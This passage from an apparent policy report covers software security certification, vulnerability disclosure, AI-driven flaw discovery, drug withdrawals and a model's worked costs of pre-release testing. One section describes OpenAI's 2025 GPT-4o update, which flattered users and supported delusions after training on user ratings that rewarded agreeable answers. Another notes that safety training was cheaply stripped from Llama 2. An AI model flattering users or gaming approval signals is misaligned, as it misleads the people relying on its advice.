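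Lipner judges that the Orange Book did more harm than good, although most large makers added C2 features such as access controls, which are now standard. Nobody knows whether they would have added them without it. In his case study for Microsoft, Stewart Baker judges this history a partial success, but he still calls standards and testing the closest thing anyone has to an answer. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, suggested on Microsoft's podcast that standards can take an organisation 80% or 90% of the way. After that, its managers have to think about what the standards leave out.

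Certification is still used for products that are small, do a few well-defined things and are hard to repair once people have them. Governments and banks, for example, require it for the chips in passports and payment cards. But it can miss serious flaws. In 2017 researchers found that a certified chip from the German company Infineon generated weak encryption keys. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards, but limited the damage because it could update the cards remotely.

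### Disclosure and patching

Someone who finds a flaw in someone else's software can tell the maker, who may ignore it, or tell the public, which includes attackers. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a compromise in which the finder reports the flaw privately, the maker confirms it and writes a patch, and they publish the details once users can protect themselves. Most published flaws receive a number in a public catalogue called CVE, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw.

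The finder usually sets a deadline, because a maker without one has little reason to hurry. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the convention as publishing the flaw 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch.

Repair improves software, but slowly. In 2006 Ozment and Schechter studied seven and a half years of flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take unusual care over security. People reported fewer flaws in the original code over time, but half of the flaws present at the start took more than two and a half years to find, and new code introduced more.

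A patch protects only those who install it, and attackers can find the flaw it fixes by comparing the old version with the new one. Organisations cannot install every patch immediately, because they have to check that it will not break anything and sometimes have to shut a system down to apply it. Their caution is reasonable, since a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024.

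Since 2021 the American cybersecurity agency CISA has published a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, to help organisations choose what to fix first. Federal agencies must fix each listed flaw by a deadline. The list had more than 1,500 entries by February 2026. It is useful because attackers ignore most flaws. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) cites an estimate from the security company VulnCheck that attackers exploit about 1.4% of them.

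Attackers are getting faster and defenders slower, according to the latest figures. The first row of the table comes from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The other rows come from Verizon's annual study, which CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* summarises.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from patch to first exploitation | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025) |
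| Median time to patch a flaw fully | 32 days | 43 days |
| Share of flaws on CISA's list that organisations fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Median number of listed flaws an organisation had to fix | 11 | 16 |
| Share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw | 20% | 31% |

The negative figure means that, on average, attackers began using the exploited flaws a week before a patch came out. It does not show that most flaws are attacked that early, because the average excludes flaws that nobody exploited, and a few that attackers used secretly for months can lower it greatly.

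Verizon's figures suggest that organisations have not reduced their efforts to fix flaws. Fixing 38% of 11 flaws means fixing about four, and so does fixing 26% of 16. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with an overall share, but it is consistent with teams repairing the same number each year while flaws accumulate. The data end in October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted discovery, so that surge cannot explain them, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out.

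### What bug bounties find and cost

Many companies pay bounties to outsiders who report flaws in their software. A 2013 study by Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner found that over three years Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in its Chrome browser, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 in Firefox. Each programme cost roughly as much as one extra security engineer, but outsiders found 28% of the flaws that Google patched in that period and 24% of those that Mozilla patched. The Pentagon spent $150,000 on its first bounty programme in 2016 and learned of 138 flaws. Officials estimated that a contractor would have charged more than $1 million for similar work.

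Bounties are therefore a cheap addition to a company's own testing, though about three-quarters of the browser flaws came from other sources. The counts also don't distinguish minor flaws from serious ones. A company that pays for reports of a hundred minor flaws may be no safer than one that pays for a report of a single serious flaw, and outsiders tend to look where rewards are easiest to earn.

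Besides paying rewards, a bounty programme needs people to read every report. The curl project, whose volunteers maintain a file-transfer tool with billions of installations, had paid about $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws by early 2026. It then ended its bounty because people were using AI to write convincing reports of flaws that did not exist. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) describes one that included an invented function and an invented crash. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* lists HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which paid for flaws in widely used open-source software, as another programme that closed because of its backlog.

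Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, found that large numbers of good reports then replaced the false ones. The good reports take longer to deal with, because a developer can spend hours or days deciding whether a well-written report describes a security flaw or an ordinary bug, although the repair is usually quick.

### Simulated attacks on financial firms

Checking software one product at a time does not show whether an organisation could stop a real intruder. Financial regulators therefore use threat-led penetration tests, in which hired experts attack a firm's live systems as its likely enemies would. The Bank of England started its programme, CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025, an EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has required financial firms selected by the authorities to undergo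 such tests, normally at least once every three years.

The details vary, but the tests follow the same course:

1. The firm and its regulator agree which services matter most, such as payments. A few people at the firm supervise the test and can stop it. The firm's security staff do not know that it is happening.
2. A threat intelligence company studies who might attack the firm and how. It collects what an attacker could find, such as staff names and leaked passwords, and writes realistic scenarios.
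3. A team of testers carries out the scenarios on the live systems. DORA's rules require at least 12 weeks for this stage, since a patient intruder would also take time to avoid notice.
4. The testers show the security staff what they did, and the two sides go through the attack together. They work out where the staff could have seen it and try variations.
5. The firm writes a repair plan with deadlines and people responsible for each item, and its supervisors follow it up.

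The testers use live systems because a copy built for testing would lack the firm's staff and their habits. Suppose they find an administrator's name on a networking site and call the help desk, which resets the administrator's password without checking who is calling. They log in, find a spreadsheet of other passwords on a shared drive, and use one to reach the payments system, where they stop. An audit of the payments software would not have revealed this route.

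Each step in this example is a weakness that British regulators reported from real tests. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests, in which the testers' tactics succeeded 469 times, an average of about 36 per test. The testers found unpatched and badly configured computers, weak passwords, staff with more access than they needed, and networks that let an intruder move freely from one part to another. Monitoring was often too poor to catch an attack early. The most common scenarios involved a compromised supplier, deceived staff, or a malicious insider.

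Few of these attacks depended on brilliant hacking. The weaknesses are not new either, since American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* quotes the regulators saying that their findings "continue to highlight gaps". In the same exercise, firms rated their own handling of threat intelligence above target in every category. Threat intelligence is only one part of security, but these ratings are a reason to test firms with a live attack rather than a questionnaire.

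A pass mark would suit these tests badly. A skilled team with enough time will usually find a way in, so the result depends on the testers as well as the firm. Firms that face different scenarios are also hard to compare, whereas a bank capital test applies the same hypothetical recession to every bank. If firms could fail, they would have reason to hire lenient testers and exclude their weakest systems. If the test leads to a repair plan instead, firms benefit more when testers find more weaknesses. Under DORA, the authority certifies only that the firm carried out the test properly, so other EU countries can accept the test without repeating it.

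A firm can be tested repeatedly and still be weak. The Bank of England warns that quick fixes often leave the underlying cause in place, and asks firms to check that each repair has reduced the risk. It also urges them to change testers between tests. The regulators do not publish how many weaknesses firms repair on time, so outsiders cannot tell how well the plans work. They could publish a combined figure for all firms without helping attackers.

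### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Banks have supervisors who can require repairs, but most makers of software and connected devices have had none. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, covers nearly all such products sold in the EU, from baby monitors to operating systems. Cars, medical devices and aircraft have their own rules.

The reporting duties took effect first, on 11 September 2026. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, give more details within 72 hours, and send a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The duties apply to products already on sale as well as new ones.

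The duties before sale are due to apply from December 2027. A maker will have to assess the product's risks, ship it with secure settings and no known exploitable flaws, and list its software components. It must then supply free security updates for as long as people can be expected to use the product, normally at least five years. Most makers will check their own compliance, but some more sensitive products, such as firewalls, will need an outside assessment before they can be sold. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide sales, whichever is higher.

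The act avoids the Common Criteria's main mistake by treating patching as part of compliance instead of a departure from the approved version. But in 2023 dozens of security experts warned that its proposed reporting rule would create a government database of unpatched flaws that would attract spies and thieves. The final law lets authorities delay sharing a report in exceptional cases, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

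Small companies may struggle with the paperwork. Martin said on Microsoft's podcast that Britain once advised small businesses to build defences fit for a nation state, which they could never have afforded. He also said that requiring products to meet standards before sale can keep new companies out. The act exempts small makers from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they must still meet its other requirements.

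### AI and the flood of new flaws

In 2026 people began to find flaws much faster than makers could repair them. The CVE catalogue gained more than 100,000 entries by 13 November, compared with about 48,000 in the whole of 2025. This was far more than FIRST, an association of security teams, had forecast in June, when it expected 66,000 for the full year (Salivio, 2026, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*). FIRST attributed the rise to better ways of finding flaws, not to worse software, and VulnCheck credits AI with most of it.

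In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, AI found software flaws faster than people could check and patch them. In April the company gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to organisations that maintain important software, and also used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By late May the model had found about 23,000 possible flaws in those projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Security experts checked 1,752 of these serious flaws and found that 91% were real. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had told them about, and some had asked the company to slow down.

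Part of the gap existed because most of the 90-day deadlines had not passed. But the gap remained almost five months after the launch, when Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's public records in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Only about a tenth of the 26,153 findings had reached a maintainer. The records listed 202 as fixed, or about 8% of those that maintainers had received. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421, which would be about 17%. The first bottleneck was therefore the people who check findings, and the second was those who repair them.

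Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck also compared severity ratings, which maintainers use to decide what to repair first. Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches odd and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details others would need to check its figures.

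A fixed deadline fails when reports arrive faster than a project can handle them. Suppose a project can handle five reports a week and receives ten. The backlog grows by five a week, and after 13 weeks it reaches 65 reports, or 13 weeks' work. From then on, every new report will pass its 90-day deadline before anyone looks at it. The finder must either publish a flaw that has no patch or keep quiet while attackers with similar tools look for the same one.

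The people who install patches are under strain too. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in one monthly release and that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help with patching. In one week of November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation regulator, and hurried patching may have caused them. That same week, CISA told organisations to patch a flaw in the programming language Java that could let attackers take over servers without a password. Oracle had a patch ready, but many organisations did not know where they were running Java. *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug* (Greig, 2026) notes that other companies' programs often contain Java.

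The number of flaws that attackers exploit has risen, but less than the number disclosed. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that monthly disclosures doubled between January and August. Google's researchers counted 141 newly disclosed flaws that attackers exploited in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the year's total would rise by about two-thirds. VulnCheck, whose count is much broader than Google's, found that the exploited share of flaws had stayed steady, which would still mean twice as many exploited flaws if disclosures doubled.

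Google found that most of the increase came from flaws that already had patches, which attackers had learned to exploit more quickly. Open-source projects are especially exposed because their developers often write repairs in public before announcing the flaw. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can use these public repairs to build working attacks, so projects have to release patches sooner. Some are doing so. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, has moved to a two-week update cycle, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026).

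Anthropic also tried to give defenders more time by initially limiting Mythos Preview to about 50 partners. In May, it said that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It promised a general release once it had better safeguards. For its public models, it lets verified security professionals work without some of the usual restrictions.

No authority required Anthropic to restrict Mythos, so this was a voluntary delay rather than an approval gate. The delay's value depends on how far Mythos was ahead of other models. Bruce Schneier denies that it finds flaws better than they do, but British government testers found that it was the first to complete both of their simulated attacks. Anthropic accepts that public models can already find many flaws, and VulnCheck credits the company with only about 0.5% of the year's total. Restricting one model could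 not have stopped the flood of newly found flaws. It may have delayed the most sophisticated attacks, but that protects people only if maintainers use the time to repair their software.

In November Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, saw evidence that its flood of patches had peaked. If AI tools find most of the old flaws and also check new code before release, software could become much safer. OpenBSD's record suggests that the stock of old flaws shrinks over time, and AI should shrink it faster if it also helps people write and test the repairs.

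### When repair is not possible

Some flaws cannot be patched. In 2019 a researcher published details of a flaw in the permanent start-up memory of every iPhone from the 4S to the X. Apple could not change that memory in phones it had already sold. The harm was limited because an attacker needed to have the phone in hand. A similar flaw that worked over the internet would have left owners with no remedy except a new phone.

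Other products can be repaired in principle, but nobody takes responsibility for doing it. In 2016 the Mirai software took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, recorders and routers, many of which still had their factory passwords, and used them to knock major websites offline. The owners had little reason to act because their devices still worked, and some makers had provided no practical way to update them. The Cyber Resilience Act makes makers responsible for updates, but it cannot help if the maker goes bankrupt.

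A patch can also be installed too late. Microsoft had released one for most versions of Windows two months before the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted about a third of English hospital trusts. That same month, attackers entered the credit agency Equifax through a flaw whose patch had been available since March, and stole the personal details of about 147 million people. Repairing the software afterwards could not make the stolen data secret again.

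A regulator can check most of these conditions before a product goes on sale. The maker should show how it will deliver patches, how quickly, for how many years, and who will take over if it closes. It should also have to send a harmless test update and measure how many devices install it within a week. If the maker cannot repair the product, or a single failure would do permanent harm, the regulator should ask for much stronger evidence before release, as buyers of passport chips already do.

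## Acting on new evidence: restriction, recall, withdrawal and revised rules

Finding a fault protects people only if someone then warns users, repairs the product or takes it off the market. A software maker can sometimes do this within days, while a drug regulator may have to argue with a company for years. Much of the difference comes from legislators' earlier decisions about how strong the evidence must be, who has to prove what, and whether the product stays on sale during the dispute.

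### Choosing a measure and a trigger

Regulators can choose from several measures, which suit different kinds of harm.

| Measure | What it does | When it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tells users about a risk | Users can avoid the harm once they know | Vioxx's 2002 label |
| Restriction | Limits who may use the product, or where | The harm falls on one group or in one setting | California's freeway ban on Waymo |
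| Pause | Stops use during an investigation | The answer may come soon | The ten-day vaccine pause, the 737 MAX grounding |
| Recall | Makes the maker repair or take back products | The fault is in products already in use | Waymo's software updates |
| Withdrawal | Ends permission to sell | The benefits no longer justify the risks for any group | Makena |

A regulator can issue a warning quickly because a warning requires less evidence and costs the maker less than stronger action would, but it works only if people follow it. Vioxx stayed on sale for more than two years after its label began to mention heart attacks.

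The evidence needed should depend on the cost of a mistake in each direction. Suppose a product prevents 1,000 serious illnesses a month if it is safe, but causes a net 5,000 a month if a suspected fault is real. If *p* is the probability that the fault is real, a pause does more good than harm when:

5,000*p* > 1,000(1 − *p*)

This holds when *p* is above one in six, or about 17%. A regulator can therefore be right to pause a product that is probably safe. Permanent withdrawal should need stronger evidence, because the benefits lost through a mistaken withdrawal keep adding up.

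A company must in principle still prove that its drug works after approval, since the FDA can withdraw a drug that the evidence no longer shows to be effective. But the agency has to start the case and answer the company's objections, and patients keep taking the drug in the meantime. American drug law, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), makes an exception for an "imminent hazard", which lets the health secretary suspend approval at once and hold the hearing later. The secretary cannot delegate this power. In 1977 the secretary used it against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood.

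### Makena

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. It received accelerated approval based on a trial of 463 women, in which 36% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on a placebo. The trial had not shown that the drug made babies healthier, so the company had to run a larger one.

The larger trial enrolled 1,708 women and found no benefit. About 11% of the women in each group gave birth before 35 weeks, and death or serious illness was about equally common among babies in the two groups. The dates below come from *Makena Withdrawal* (Brennan, 2019) and *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023). Celia Witten, an FDA official, ran the hearing.

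| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2009 | The confirmatory trial begins |
| February 2011 | The FDA grants accelerated approval |
| October 2018 | The trial's last patient visit |
| March 2019 | The company announces that the trial has failed |
| October 2019 | Outside advisers vote 9 to 7 for withdrawal |
| October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal, and the company requests a hearing |
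| August 2021 | The FDA grants the hearing |
| October 2022 | After a three-day hearing, advisers vote 14 to 1 against leaving the drug on sale |
| April 2023 | The FDA withdraws approval |

The trial caused the longest delay. Because American doctors were already prescribing Makena, few of their patients would risk getting a placebo, so the company recruited most of the women in Russia and Ukraine. The FDA extended the deadlines for the required studies by two years. Meanwhile, according to Brennan, the drug brought its owner, Amag, more than $1 billion.

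After the trial failed, it took another four years to remove Makena from the market. The FDA took almost a year after the first vote to propose withdrawal, then ten months to grant a hearing and another 14 to hold it. Witten describes disputes over documents and long exchanges about the questions for the advisers. The acting commissioner had also stepped aside because of earlier involvement with the drug. The company had little reason to hurry, since it could sell Makena until the end of the process.

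Covis, which had bought Amag, argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk and that the drug might still help those at higher risk. It pointed to a subgroup of 87 women who seemed to benefit, but they were only 5% of the participants, and Covis itself called the analysis "hypothesis generating". FDA reviewers found no benefit in any subgroup that the researchers had specified in advance.

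Several advisers noted that the trial had not proved Makena useless, and one said "we're basically back to square zero". The decision therefore depended on who had the burden of proof. No trial can show that a drug has no effect in anyone, so an agency that had to prove this could never remove an ineffective drug. Witten recommended withdrawal because Makena had known risks, such as blood clots, and no demonstrated benefit.

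Covis also said it could run another trial more easily if Makena stayed on the market. Most of the advisers disagreed. The patient representative among them said that if the drug was on sale, she would find a way to get it rather than join a trial in which she might receive a placebo.

Doctors responded to the trial sooner than the agency did. Covis reported that use had fallen by 45% since the trial's publication, so publishing the result had protected some patients long before the withdrawal, although more than half of the use had continued.

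After the second vote, Covis agreed to withdraw Makena but asked for 21 weeks to wind down sales, according to Citeline's *End Of An Accelerated Approval Odyssey*. The FDA refused. On 6 April it ended approval of Makena and eight generic versions, though it acknowledged that distributors and clinics already had some supplies (FDA, 2023). Fortune (2023) reported that the agency had never before forced a drug with accelerated approval off the market. In 2011 the FDA had withdrawn approval of the cancer drug Avastin for breast cancer, but the drug stayed on sale for other cancers.

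### What Congress changed in 2022

Congress changed the procedure in December 2022, too late for Makena, because the new rules did not cover cases already under way. The current law is in the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*. The FDA can use the faster procedure on any of four grounds:

- The company has not carried out a required study with due diligence.
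- The study has failed to confirm the expected benefit.
- Other evidence shows that the drug is "not shown to be safe or effective".
- The company has promoted the drug with false or misleading material.

The company still gets notice and an explanation, and it can meet the commissioner and appeal in writing, while the public can comment. But the FDA no longer has to hold a full hearing, and must consult advisers only if the company asks and none have already considered the matter. Advisers had already voted on Makena in 2019, so under these rules the FDA would not have needed a second vote.

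Congress also tried to prevent slow trials. By the date of approval, the FDA must now set conditions for the confirmatory study, which can include enrolment targets, and companies must report progress about every 180 days. Requiring the trial to be under way before approval is not enough, since Makena's trial began 15 months before approval and still took almost nine years. Enrolment targets would have revealed the problem much earlier, but they would have helped only if the FDA was willing to act when the company missed them.

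The FDA first used the new procedure on Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The withdrawal took seven months from proposal to final order, according to Pink Sheet's *Oncopeptides’ Pepaxto Withdrawal Speeds Through In 7 Months Under Expedited Procedures*. At that speed, Makena would have lost its approval in about May 2021, almost two years earlier than it did. Peter Marks, a senior FDA official at the time, told Pink Sheet that not having to prepare for another hearing helped.

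Pepaxto was an easier case, though. Its maker had stopped selling it in the United States in 2021, so the drug was not on sale during the dispute. The seven months also count only the time after the proposal. The FDA had warned doctors in July 2021 that patients in the confirmatory trial seemed to die sooner on Pepaxto, and it issued the final order two and a half years later.

The law sets no deadlines for the steps of a withdrawal. In draft guidance from December 2024, the FDA suggested that 30 days should generally be enough for a company to appeal and for the public to comment. It also said it would normally withdraw a drug once it had established that the benefit was unconfirmed. The guidance was still not final in May 2026, according to Clinical Leader (2026).

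### Approvals that expire

In the European Union, the conditional authorisation given to a medicine approved on incomplete evidence expires after one year unless it is renewed. To renew it, the company must report on the studies it still owes, and a committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) reassesses the medicine's benefits and risks. In the United States, a company that does nothing keeps its approval until the FDA acts.

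The difference is smaller in practice, because an authorisation stays valid while officials consider a renewal application filed on time. Renewal can also become routine. The EU conditionally approved Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in 2014, and kept renewing the approval although two later trials missed their main goals. The EMA's committee recommended against another renewal in September 2023. The company asked the committee to reconsider, the European Commission later sent the question back to it, and the approval ended only in March 2025. The process took 18 months, more than twice as long as Pepaxto's withdrawal.

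European regulators acted faster on Tavneos, a drug for rare diseases of the blood vessels, although it had an ordinary approval. The Commission asked for a review in January 2026 after doubts arose about the data from the main trial. EMA's *Tavneos* (2026) reports that the committee concluded in June that the benefits were "no longer proven" to outweigh the risks. That wording leaves the burden of proof with the company. The Commission revoked the approval on 4 August, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *EU Finalizes Tavneos Withdrawal as European Commission Confirms Data Integrity Findings* (2026).

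In April, the FDA proposed withdrawing Tavneos. It had approved the drug in 2021 on condition that the maker run a further study of liver damage and other safety risks. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, reports that by autumn 2025 the study had enrolled 21 of its planned 300 patients. The FDA had meanwhile found dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused.

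An approval that expired unless the company had enrolled, say, 150 patients by a fixed date would have forced a decision sooner. Anyone can check whether a company has met such a target, whereas a general review of benefits and risks gives both sides more to argue about. Renewals take staff time, so they make most sense for products approved on limited evidence.

### Rules with a review date

New evidence can also show that a rule is wrong. Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen (2010) used the term "planned adaptation" for programmes in which a regulator commits in advance to revising its rules and produces the knowledge needed to revise them. They found few examples in American environmental, health and safety regulation. Many agencies promise a review, but a review can achieve little if nobody has collected new data.

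Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener (2019) distinguish adaptive rules that leave each change to officials from those that adjust automatically. The Federal Reserve's rule for unemployment in its stress scenarios is automatic. Officials cannot easily delay an automatic change, but the formula behind it covers only what its designers thought to measure.

Scheduled review of American air pollution limits has both worked and failed. Since 1977 the law has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on common pollutants every five years, with advice from independent scientists. In 1997 the agency set its first limits for fine particles, including an annual average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. Industry groups doubted the studies that linked particles to early deaths. Congress paid for more research, and an independent institute reanalysed the original data and confirmed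 the main findings. The EPA lowered the annual limit to 12 micrograms in 2012 and to 9 in 2024. In November 2025, under a new administration, it asked a court to cancel the 2024 reduction.

Lead was on the same five-year review schedule. The EPA set a limit of 1.5 micrograms in 1978. Its staff reviewed the evidence around 1990, but the agency kept the limit and then let the reviews lapse, even as researchers found that smaller amounts of lead could harm children's intelligence. An environmental group in Missouri, where a large lead smelter operated, sued in 2004. A court ordered the EPA to finish a review, and in 2008 the agency cut the limit to 0.15 micrograms.

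The particle review was also late, and the 1997 decision followed a lawsuit and a court deadline. The schedule was useful mainly because outsiders could enforce it. Legislators could give the public a similar right to sue, or write rules that tighten automatically if the regulator misses a review.

### Stability, capture and dependence

Companies object that they need stable rules. A firm that spends ten years developing a drug can lose its investment if the standard changes in year eight, and that risk alone may put investors off. A published schedule for revising rules is at least easier to plan around than sudden announcements like those the FDA made in 2025 and 2026. With a schedule, a company knows when the rule may change but not how, so regulators should also give notice before a change takes effect. The interval between revisions should suit the technology, because five years is short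 for a power station and very long for software.

Reviewing rules also creates a risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Each review gives companies a chance to weaken the rule, and they can usually afford more experts than the public can. Politicians can interfere too. In 2018 the EPA disbanded its panel of outside experts on particles, and in 2020 it left the limits unchanged. But fixed rules don't prevent capture. Lead polluters benefited for years from a review that was never finished. A regulator can make interference harder to hide by stating beforehand which findings would justify a stricter or looser rule. Legislators can also protect the regulator's advisers from dismissal during a review.

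The hardest objection is that evidence often arrives after people have come to depend on the product. Makena was the only approved drug for its purpose, and its supporters argued that removing it would hurt Black women most, because they give birth prematurely more often. An FDA adviser replied, "Nobody needs a drug that doesn't work." That is a good answer for Makena, but not for a product that helps most of its users and harms a few.

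In such cases a regulator can close the product to new users first and give existing users time to switch. The EMA's committee advised doctors not to start new patients on Tavneos and to move existing ones to other treatments, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. A regulator can also limit the number of users until the main uncertainties are resolved, so that fewer people depend on the product if it is later withdrawn.

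### An AI update withdrawn within days

Companies that run software on their own servers can undo a release much faster. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat (2025) described reports that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

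OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released and then withdrew a model update. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored early use and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the withdrawal was complete five days after the release began.

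OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated tests looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable figures and released the update.

The user trial was badly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers, and then judged the result partly by the same kind of ratings. Learning to please people would therefore raise a model's score on such a test. OpenAI also found that several changes had looked beneficial separately but may have caused the problem together.

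Afterwards OpenAI voluntarily promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the figures looked good. It had also chosen its own trigger for the rollback, and no regulator was responsible for deciding whether five days was fast enough. Restoring the old model could not undo decisions that users had already made on the newer model's advice.

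Software users can become dependent as well. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model that August, many users complained that they missed it, and the company brought it back for paying customers within days.

### Releases that cannot be undone

OpenAI could restore the old version because every copy of the new one ran on computers under its control. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said of the GPT-4o episode that an open model could not have been rolled back. A developer can remove the files from its website or publish a better version, but it cannot delete other people's copies or make those people update.

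In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted them publicly, and Meta's removal requests did not stop the copies from spreading. Users can also change a model once they have its weights. Later that year, researchers removed most of the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

A hospital benefits from the permanence of a downloaded model because it can keep a version it has tested, and no company can take it away. For many models, even the worst plausible failure would be too mild to require a recall. But permanence is a problem for models that could do serious harm, because a flaw found a month after release will stay in circulation.

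A designer can compare releases by estimating how much harm a fault would do before it was removed:

harm = harm per day × (days to notice + days to decide + days to remove)

A fault that injures ten people a day will injure 450 if it takes 30 days to notice the fault, 10 to decide what to do and 5 to remove it. Better monitoring shortens only the first of these delays. The table divides real cases into the same stages.

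| Product | Release to clear evidence | Evidence to decision | Decision to removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makena (US) | 8 years | 4 years | Immediate, except for stock already distributed |
| Tavneos (EU) | 4 years | 7 months | Immediate |
| GPT-4o update | 3 days | Less than a day | About a day |
| Downloadable weights | Varies | Varies | Never complete |

Relying on monitoring is justified only as far as the release can be undone in time. A regulator should therefore estimate all three delays before it accepts monitoring in place of further tests. It can ask a company that hosts its own software to demonstrate a rollback and to name the person who can order one at a weekend. A developer that plans to let anyone download a model's weights has to find the serious faults before publication. It can first offer the model on its own servers, where it can still withdraw it, but this will not reveal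 what people might do once they can alter the weights.

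## Weighing delay against harm: models and measured effects on innovation

Even a regulator who could withdraw a harmful product in time has to decide whether to test it before release. The decision depends on how much harm requiring approval would prevent and how much benefit it would delay.

### A worked choice

Suppose a product will be useful for the next 60 months, until something better replaces it. If it is safe, it yields a benefit of 10 a month, in millions of dollars or any other unit. It has a 5% chance of being harmful, in which case it causes harm of 100 a month until monitoring stops it after 6 months. A regulator can release the product now or hold it for 12 months of testing. Testing catches 80% of harmful products and rejects no safe ones.

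Releasing the product now is worth:

0.95 × 600 − 0.05 × 600 = 540

The gate leaves only 48 months of benefit and lets through one harmful product in five, so it is worth:

0.95 × 480 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 600 = 450

Immediate release is better by 90, because the gate prevents expected harm of 24 but gives up expected benefits of 114.

The answer can change if the harm is irreversible. Suppose a harmful product does all its damage at once, before anyone can react, and call the loss *L*. Releasing now is worth 570 − 0.05*L*, and the gate is worth 456 − 0.01*L*. The gate is better when *L* is more than 2,850, almost five times what a safe product would yield over its whole life.

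The next table returns to the harm that monitoring can stop, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Starting value | The gate is better if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the product is harmful | 5% | Above 20% |
| Time taken to stop a harmful product | 6 months | Above 28.5 months |
| Cost of a harmful product | 100 a month | Above 475 a month |
| Length of the gate | 12 months | Below about 2.5 months |
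| Share of harmful products caught | 80% | No value is high enough |

Some of these thresholds can be reached in practice. Makena stayed on sale for four years after its second trial failed, well beyond the 28.5-month threshold. The last row shows that a more accurate test would hardly help here. A perfect test would raise the gate's value from 450 to 456, while shortening the gate by one month would add 9.5. If the irreversible loss were 10,000, however, each extra percentage point of detection would add 5, so two points would add slightly more than shortening the gate by a month.

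The example assumes that the gate never rejects a safe product, which favors the gate because real gates reject some. If this one rejected 10% of safe products, the irreversible loss would have to exceed 3,990 to justify it. The example also assumes that the product becomes obsolete on the same date however late it arrives, which counts against the gate. If a year's delay also put off the product's successor by a year, the product would still have 60 useful months, and the gate would be worth 564, more than immediate release.

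A regulator could also release the product to a tenth of users for six months, then to everyone if no harm appears. If monitoring works as well on that smaller group, this pilot is worth about 516. For an irreversible loss that grows with the number of users, the pilot beats the gate at any size of loss, and beats full release once *L* exceeds 1,140. But a tenth of users may be too few to reveal a rare harm. Some losses also don't shrink when there are fewer users, since one escaped organism can do as much damage as a hundred.

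### Regulation and liability

Even without a regulator, companies have a reason to be careful, because people they harm can sue them. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four things that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules work better: who knows more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm they did, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

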